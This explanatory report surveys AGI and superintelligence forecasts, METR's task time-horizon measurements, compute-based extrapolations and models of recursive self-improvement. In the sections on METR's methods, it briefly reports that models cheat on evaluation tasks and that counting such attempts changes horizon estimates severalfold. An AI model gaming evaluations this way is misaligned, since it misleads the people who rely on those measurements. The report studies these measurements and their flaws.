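One reader, who uses AI at work every day, told Patel that he saw nothing like this happening. Patel partly agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful, and he thinks it "totally wrong" to suppose that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. His date therefore depends on AI research being easier to automate than most office work.

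The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious about 2027, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year below 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks many who changed their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because METR mostly confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace.

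Erdil is the most informative of the doubters, because he has given numbers and discussed the autumn's evidence with people who interpret it differently. In the podcast *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, he put the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10–20%. Naam (2026) had argued against the same idea two months earlier in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, but that was before METR's report.

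It is harder to tell what three better-known sceptics think now, because their arguments predate the results that changed Christiano's and Patel's views. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued much the same. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

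| Person | Event | Date | Probability | Grounds | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI does the cognitive tasks most people do | Before 2028 | 65% | Not reported | Co-founder of Google DeepMind |
| Hassabis | AI has the full range of human cognitive abilities | About 2028–2029 | None given | Not reported | Head of Google DeepMind |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "Likely" if scaling laws hold | Scaling laws | Head of Anthropic, which went public in November |
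| Altman | The singularity | "On the eve" | None given | AI speeds up AI research | Head of OpenAI |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | By November 2027 | About 1/3, without a slowdown | Mathematics, METR's report | OpenAI Foundation board; works on AI safety |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None given | Mathematics, automated AI research | Hosts a podcast that covers AI |
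| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | Companies' reported pace | Writes a newsletter about AI |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion, AI beats any expert | Within about three years | Over 50% | Automated AI research | Co-author of *AI 2027* |
| Erdil | The same | Within about three years | 10–20% | Too little evidence of a runaway process | Works at Google DeepMind |
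| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% | As above | As above |

### Different milestones and real disagreements

Legg's date for AGI is a year or two earlier than Hassabis's, but it refers to minimal AGI, while Hassabis's definition is much closer to what Legg calls full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027 and full AGI takes another three to six years, Legg's date for full AGI is between late 2030 and late 2033. On that comparison, Hassabis is more optimistic than Legg, unless Legg has shortened the interval since the earlier interview.

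Christiano's and Patel's forecasts are also closer than they sound, since a person could consistently give superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving by November 2027 and expect it by 2030. Similarly, Daniel Kokotajlo told Patel that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not" in 2027. Mowshowitz considers much the same event slightly less likely than not, so the two may differ by only about ten percentage points.

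Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the evidence. When both gave probabilities for the same event over the same few years, Kokotajlo's was at least two and a half times Erdil's. Comparing Kokotajlo's 2027 with Erdil's 2040 exaggerates the gap, because the first date is for superintelligence and the second is for full automation. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed stock of chips and little new real-world data. Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove present weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data models need to learn. Erdil accepts that such a feedback loop could produce ten years of progress in six months, but sees too little evidence that it would run for long.

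Events in 2027 should help decide between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, but he allows that the automation of AI research might not come until 2028 or 2029, so a 2027 without superintelligence would count against his view without refuting it.

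The early forecasts of November are not independent of one another, either. Christiano, Patel and Mowshowitz were all discussing the same METR report. Patel's essay thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the research and writing. The mathematician Olle Häggström had begun to think that transformative change might come within months, and he wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview had pushed him further that way. If METR's estimate were misleading, most of these dates would move together.

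### What company leaders know and what they gain

The usual argument for listening to company leaders is that they see systems months before the public does, which is a good reason to trust them about the next few months. Todd found that they had been only a little too optimistic over the previous year and a half. But seeing an unreleased model does not reveal whether scaling laws will hold until 2028, or how far AI can improve itself. Working inside a leading company also does not lead everyone to accept early dates, since Erdil, who has the same employer as Legg and Hassabis, does not accept them.

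The usual argument against company leaders' forecasts is that excitement about AI brings in money. Anthropic is an unusually clear example. In 2024 Amodei wrote that spending too much time "talking your book", or promoting one's own investments, was bad for the soul. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) reports that two years later he told investors AI would eliminate cancer and Alzheimer's disease within a decade, in a video for the company's stock market flotation. The flotation also affects how to read METR's report from the same month. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) points out that Anthropic stood to gain from signs of acceleration and did not let METR publish some of the data.

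However, hype alone is a poor explanation for some of what these leaders say. In September, Amodei called AI's exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Altman said on the December podcast that AI companies need common limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and called this a regretful conclusion for a natural accelerationist. Such warnings may also advertise a product's power, but binding limits would hurt both companies considerably, and Christiano's proposal that they stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better would hurt them more.

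An incentive to give early dates makes a leader's forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the forecast false. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that AGI will arrive within three years, and a company head would predict this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were not. The prediction should raise the reader's belief only to 39%. If a disinterested expert would make the same prediction 60% of the time when it was true and 15% when it was not, the reader's belief should rise to 63%. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a change of mind by a former doubter like Patel can be stronger evidence than another confident statement from a chief executive.

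By the same reasoning, a change in a leader's date is more informative than the date itself. Hassabis had much the same reasons to talk up AI at the start of 2026 as he did in October, so commercial interest does not easily explain why his window moved closer. Amodei's window has hardly moved. Kanchwala notes that in January 2025 Amodei gave a window of two to three years, ending in early 2028, for AI that outperforms nearly everyone at nearly everything. Amodei's June 2026 statement extends that by only a few months.

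## How does extrapolating computing power and test results produce a date?

To extrapolate a date, a forecaster picks a quantity that has grown at a steady rate, decides what level would amount to human-level AI, and works out when the trend will reach it. The older method uses the computing power used in training. Since 2025, forecasters have relied more on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In both cases, they know the growth rate fairly well and the required level much less well.

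### Computing power and the biological anchors

The best-known forecast of the older kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", a draft for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to date transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knew how much training such a system would need, so she took the human brain and evolution as guides. The calculation has four steps:

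1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train the system with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Project how fast better algorithms will reduce that number. Cotra expected it to halve every two to three years.
3. Project how many operations a developer can afford, which is the budget for the largest training run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. Cotra had the budget doubling every two years, up to a ceiling, and the operations per dollar doubling every two and a half.
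4. Find the year in which the affordable number overtakes the required one.

Cotra entered a range of values at each step, so the result was a spread of dates, with a median near 2050.

The first step was by far the weakest. Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for 10^9 seconds, or roughly thirty years). Her highest was all the computation performed by animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. The estimates in between were for training a brain-scale neural network, and they depended on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, but one that learns to run a business might wait weeks, and training it could then take around a million times as much computation.

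At Cotra's growth rates, the second and third steps together multiply available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, by about 2.5 each year. A thousandfold error in the first step therefore moves the date by nearly eight years. Growing from the lowest anchor to the highest would take 43 years at that rate.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she lowered her estimate of the computing power required. She reasoned that an AI that could automate AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that it might not need training with slow feedback, which takes more compute. By early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the current growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year. At that rate,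 a thousandfold error in the estimated requirement shifts the date by only three years, but the shift would be larger if spending on chips levelled off.

The same post also shows that computing power is only loosely tied to what AI can do. Historically, training compute and the length of tasks AI could complete both grew three- to fourfold a year. In 2024 and 2025, task length grew about tenfold a year, while compute costs rose no faster. The post attributes this to companies finding a cheap new source of ability in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

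### How METR measures a time horizon

Task length measures output, so projecting it doesn't require guessing what a given amount of training will achieve. Ordinary test scores also measure output, but they are hard to project because, as *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* explains, nobody has yet written the tests that would challenge the AI of 2035. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts easy and hard tests on a single scale.

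Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* adds that the professionals earned extra pay for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts, or an estimate where METR has no reliable human times. The AI then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.

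METR fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance that the AI succeeds at a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

where h is the 50% time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Extending a curve through those two points gives a 99% horizon of about eight seconds. That figure should not be taken literally, and METR publishes nothing above 80%, partly because a handful of broken tasks could distort the answer. But many jobs need better than four successes in five, so the choice of success rate matters a great deal.

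A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the odds on a particular task may be much better or worse. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, because a person who already knows the code would be much quicker.

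### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, then

time to target = doubling time × log2(target ÷ current horizon)

The doubling time depends on which models and tasks are used to calculate it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the original set of 170 tasks with an enlarged set of 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
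|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Changing the tasks alone made progress since 2023 look about a fifth faster. Estimates for a single year vary even more. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 when the year was two-thirds over, while *METR Time Horizons* later put it at about three months. Reasonable round figures for the doubling time are four months for the recent trend and seven months for the long-run trend.

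METR put the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, at 3 hours 6 minutes. If the target is a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, it is 645 times as long, or 9.3 doublings away. At four months per doubling, the trend reaches it in 37 months, in May 2029. At seven months per doubling, it takes 65 months, until September 2031. At 89 days per doubling, the date would be July 2028.

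Extrapolations from later models start closer to the target. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026, based on their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines several dozen tests. Naam does not believe that this figure describes real work. He estimates an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google by comparing the figure with data the companies have released on how well AI handles their internal tasks.

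| Starting point, at 80% success | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 9.3 | May 2029 | September 2031 |
| 26.7 hours, Naam's reconstruction, September 2026 | 6.2 | September 2028 | April 2030 |
| 12 minutes, work inside OpenAI, September 2026 | 13.3 | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |

### Test tasks and real work

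Naam's comparison strengthens an objection METR has always made to careless uses of its graph. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. Most jobs involve other people and unwritten goals. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

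Results from November 2026 support the same conclusion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

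The usual reply is that a lower level need not mean slower growth. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons were at very different levels, though, and much of the data was weaker than in the original study. If real work lags behind the tests by a constant factor, the lag only delays the date. Even the 133-fold gap between Naam's reconstruction and OpenAI's figure is about seven doublings, or 28 months on the faster trend.

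Naam argues that the gap is widening. He reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If he is right, the date in the last row of the table is too early. This is the most serious challenge to the method, though it rests on four months of data from one company. Naam also discusses three criticisms of his comparison: the index may be a poor basis for estimating horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he has data for, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

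### Too few hard tasks

The 228 tasks also include too few long ones to measure the best models reliably. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR calls any horizon estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March that seemed much too low. Cotra noted that Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it.

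With so few long tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects on the estimates. Correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The treatment of cheating can matter far more. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR endorsed none of the three estimates. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, a difference of a year and a half on the faster trend.

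The growth rate is more robust than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The author could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend. *WeirdML time horizons* applies the method to a separate set of machine-learning tasks, using language models to estimate how long a person would need. Its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's recent figure, but its time horizon for Opus 4.6 is 38 hours, about three times Cotra's figure.

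This has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 2.3 in the starting point shifts the date by five months, while assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of four shifts the date calculated for Mythos by more than two years. The 80% horizon is also a safer starting point than the 50% one, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is in a range where METR still has plenty of tasks.

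### Whether the trend will bend

The extrapolation assumes that the doubling time stays constant. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Todd reports that many people still expect growth to become faster than exponential, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to carry on for several months. One of Todd's readers replied that a junior developer who handles multi-week tasks well is not necessarily ready to lead a project lasting years.

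Even a small, steady change in the doubling time shifts the forecast date. If the first doubling after Mythos Preview takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours after 25 months, compared with 37 months if every doubling takes four. By month 40 it is infinite. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, reaching 2,000 hours takes 57 months. A few noisy measurements are not enough to tell these cases apart.

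Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to tell whether progress has accelerated. From Anthropic's own index of test results, Todd expected an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. METR's figure was half that, though still three times the horizon of a model released about two months earlier. Todd thought the jump was more likely to come from an unusually large training run, or from chance, than from a lasting acceleration. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow during 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets and companies could no longer expand it cheaply. Some readers of that post thought the slowdown was already visible in the 80% horizons, which had grown more slowly than the 50% ones.

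Part of the speedup since 2023 may also come from measuring difficulty by how long tasks take people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. On METR's enlarged task set, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two years later, had one of an hour. The recent trend thus includes some easier doublings, and a forecaster who projects it forward may be assuming that later doublings will be as easy.

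Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI ability has units of equal size, so it makes no sense to ask whether ability is growing exponentially. That seems right, but forecasting when AI will complete year-long software tasks doesn't require such a measure. Forecasting AGI does, or at least requires some reason to think that a particular time horizon is enough for AGI.

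### What horizon would be enough?

No such horizon has general support. The 2,000-hour target is a convention, and a forecaster could equally choose a working month or a forty-year career. Starting from Mythos Preview, the four-month trend reaches those two targets in early 2028 and early 2031. The dates are only three years apart because, under exponential growth, even a large change in the target moves the date relatively little. On the seven-month trend, they are more than five years apart.

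*METR Time Horizons* suggests that horizons of about six months would let AI companies do their research twice as fast, with broadly human-level AI following soon after. The six-month threshold may be too high. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) dates the rough doubling of Anthropic's pace, which METR credits mainly to AI, to October 2025. Measured horizons since then have been only hours long.

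Very long tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. METR counts only work that nobody can split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. People seldom do a year of such work alone, and METR could hardly pay someone to spend a year on a test. The scale cannot measure superintelligence, because a task that no human can complete has no human completion time. On the most favourable reading, the dates in the table are for an AI that succeeds four times out of five at software tasks that would take one person a year.

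## How do models get from automated AI research to superintelligence?

Forecasters who expect superintelligence by 2027 or 2028 think AI progress will first speed up a great deal, because AI will take over the research that improves it. METR's trend alone does not lead to superintelligence that soon. The mathematician I. J. Good made the argument for such a speedup in 1965, reasoning that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such work could design still better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

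Good was too sure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress could slow down even if AI did all of the research. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or the research might need something AI can't supply, such as more chips. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people mean different things by it. Some writers apply it to any help AI gives to AI research, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can develop its own successor without people, and adds that "we are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues ask the more definite question of whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed.

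### From *AI 2027* to the AI Futures Model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain that automates its coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. The forecasters behind the story estimated how long each step between milestones would take human researchers without AI's help, and then how much AI would speed up the work. A step that would take people eight years, for example, would take four months if AI made research 24 times as fast.

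The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, simulates the inputs to the research, mainly chips, human staff and AI labour. The AI Futures Project has data for only some of the model's settings and uses "intuitive guesses" for the rest, so it runs the model many times with different values. The new model corrects a mistake in the old timelines calculation, which implied that if AI doubled the pace of software research, progress would stay twice as fast indefinitely, as though improvements never became harder to find. The old calculation also left out the computing power that experiments use.

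The model has three stages. AI first learns to do all of a company's coding, then learns to choose experiments as well as the best human researcher, and finally improves itself without human researchers.

### Automating coding

The first stage ends when the leading company has enough effective compute for an Automated Coder. Nobody knows how much that is, so the forecasters infer it from a trend in what AI can do. They originally extended the trend in METR's time horizons, guessed what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and allowed for changes in the growth rate. Growth could slow if companies run short of chips, money or recruits, and could speed up if AI accelerates research or if longer tasks turn out to need few new skills.

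Two of these choices have a very large effect. The first is the required 80% horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The second is whether horizons will grow exponentially or faster. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, switching to plain exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

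In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the requirement. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log2[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. These imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and a date of May 2028. His overall forecast at the time, which also drew on the full model and his own judgment, was November 2027. The table changes one of his three estimates at a time.

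| Change | Reason for considering it | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.2 | Top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Present uplift 4 | Average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | Trend in Anthropic's surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed 32 | Median in the full AI Futures Model | September 2028 |

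None of these changes moves the date by more than about a year, which is an advantage over using time horizons. The weak point is the estimate of present uplift, because the results of METR's study and Anthropic's survey differ so much. METR thinks its own figure is too low, since people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in a study where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate consistently, that would affect the starting point more than the doubling time.

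The other new method uses AI companies' revenue to judge how close they are to an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project had tried a cruder version in December 2025, when leading AI companies had sales of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, sales would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. It is unclear how much revenue would indicate any particular ability, and every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

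All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. But the methods are probably not very independent, because the success of coding agents has raised time horizons, uplift and revenue together. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler model, with eight parameters, based on the AI Futures Model. It gave a later date for a somewhat different event. METR's *Notes* summarise the model's February 2026 result as 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

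### Automating research taste

A company with an Automated Coder can write the software for any experiment almost at once, but it doesn't have enough chips to run them all. Research taste therefore matters more as coding gets easier, because choosing experiments well produces more progress from the same chips.

In the AI Futures Model, the time from an Automated Coder to a Superhuman AI Researcher depends on three things:

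- how much automated coding speeds up research before the shortage of chips for experiments holds it back
- how good the AI's taste already is when it finishes automating coding
- how quickly its taste improves as effective compute grows

The group estimates the last of these indirectly, from how long AI has taken to go from weak to outstanding human performance on various other measures. It also estimates how much more the best researchers get from each experiment than typical ones do. Neither estimate shows how fast an AI would acquire taste in AI research in particular. Kokotajlo checked whether the results were sensible and found that, with his December settings, AI's taste matched a typical AI company researcher's around when AI made coding ten times as fast, which seemed about right to him.

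The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating more tasks will be enough to remove people from research. In a note on Substack, he predicted that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would keep the work between the tasks, which is hard to describe but still essential, so automating even 100% of tasks would bring no sudden jump. He cites software engineering as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

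A Superhuman AI Researcher, however, has to replace the whole research staff, including whatever they do between tasks. Narayanan's argument is therefore a reason to expect a long second stage, but it doesn't show what would happen afterward.

### The feedback equation

Once AI does all the research, better software has two opposite effects. It gives the company more AI labour from the same chips, but it also uses up the easier improvements. To see which effect is stronger, let S be software quality, measured by how much AI labour a fixed set of chips provides. Let r be the number of doublings of S that a company gains each time it doubles its cumulative research input. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, then

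growth rate of S ∝ S^(1 − 1/r)

The formula divides the growth in research needed by the growth in AI labour. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the company now has twice as much AI labour to do it. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. At r = 2, the research needed grows by a factor of 1.41 while the labour doubles, so the next doubling takes 0.71 times as long. At r = 0.7, the research needed grows by a factor of 2.69, so the next doubling takes 1.35 times as long.

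The table shows what this means over several doublings if the first takes six months. That pace is illustrative, but not far from a recent estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold improvement | Time to a 1,000-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 5 years |
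| 0.79 | 1.2 | 3.7 years | 13 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.9 years | 27 years |

A 1,000-fold improvement takes three months longer than a 32-fold one when r is 2, but 22 years longer when r is 0.7, because progress slows too much to sustain an explosion. The equation ignores that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. Accounting for this makes both the acceleration and the slowdown more gradual, but progress still speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

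Taken literally, the r = 2 case reaches infinite quality after 20.5 months. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. He also shows why the equation may overstate the speed of improvement before that point. It assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next, but a company often has to train a new model before it benefits. If each cycle of improvement takes at least some minimum time, such as a week, software can still improve faster than exponentially, but it can't reach infinite quality in a finite time. In August the AI Futures Project began simulating the training of new models, which reduced the chance of a very fast explosion in its results.

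Ord also points out that the equation could understate progress. It treats better software as more labour, as if a company could only hire more researchers of the same quality. A company could also use its AI to make the next system more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that helped more than adding labour.

### How well anyone knows r

*AI 2027* used an r of 1.56 in one place and 2.77 in another, so each doubling took 0.78 or 0.64 times as long as the one before. The forecasters derived r from their own guess about how long people would need to get from automated coding to a Superhuman AI Researcher. The AI Futures Model makes a comparable calculation for gains from better research taste alone, with no extra chips. In the median case of the December version, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.79. The same group's central estimate had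 therefore fallen from well above the threshold to below it in eight months. But doublings still became faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as in *AI 2027*.

We can also estimate r from past data. If algorithms have improved at a steady rate, r is roughly that rate divided by the growth rate of research input, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues put both rates at threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1, the threshold. They also list other estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the table shows the r that each implies. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

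| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | r, if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | The whole development process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | The whole development process | 2.1 |

The resulting values imply anything from a quick fizzle to an explosion. Research input is also uncertain. AI companies publish total staff numbers but seldom say how many are researchers, and outsiders have little information on the computing power behind models released since 2024. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. If research input is now more than tripling each year, the tenfold estimate implies an r lower than 2.1.

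The simple equation also takes for granted that AI has replaced the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues have a version for the present, when people and AI work together. Progress can sustain its own acceleration if

r × a × c > 1

Here, a is how much research effort rises with AI's ability, and c is how much that ability rises with better algorithms. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate c at about 6.5. If r is 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic about 15% more productive.

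The best available figure for a is much rougher. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and they use the fourfold uplift in Anthropic's survey as a generous figure for the end. This works out at 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. However, if algorithms improve tenfold a year while research input triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. The 9% is also an average over the period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. They made the calculation before METR's November report on Anthropic.

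Naam is much more pessimistic about the loop. In his September essay, he estimated that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the gap between 9% and 15% is less than a factor of two. If the rest of his calculation matches that of Cunningham and colleagues, his range implies that AI had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. In that case, he disagrees with the optimists mainly about how much AI helps researchers today, which companies could measure much better than they do. Naam asks for better data and says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

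### Harder ideas and scarce chips

Economists usually expect a low r, because companies in industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. Naam adds that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the present pace. If ideas become twice as hard to find while AI doubles what researchers can do, progress doesn't speed up. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined the evidence and concluded that feedback from fully automated research could overcome these diminishing returns. AI differs from farming partly because better AI can itself do the research that leads to further improvements.

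Early gains may also mislead people who extrapolate from them. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have observed that agents so far pick only the low-hanging fruit. A company could therefore see a burst of improvements when it first uses AI, then a slowdown once the easy ones are gone. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

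Progress on one part of the work can also leave another part untouched. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each take half the computing power, and AI improves one until it needs almost none. The total falls by only about half, and further work on that step can save little more. AI would then have to improve the other step. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, likewise accepts that AI is improving AI but doesn't expect a fast takeoff as a result. The apple-picking argument is weaker if each generation of AI can reach higher branches than the last, and early models' results can't show whether later ones will.

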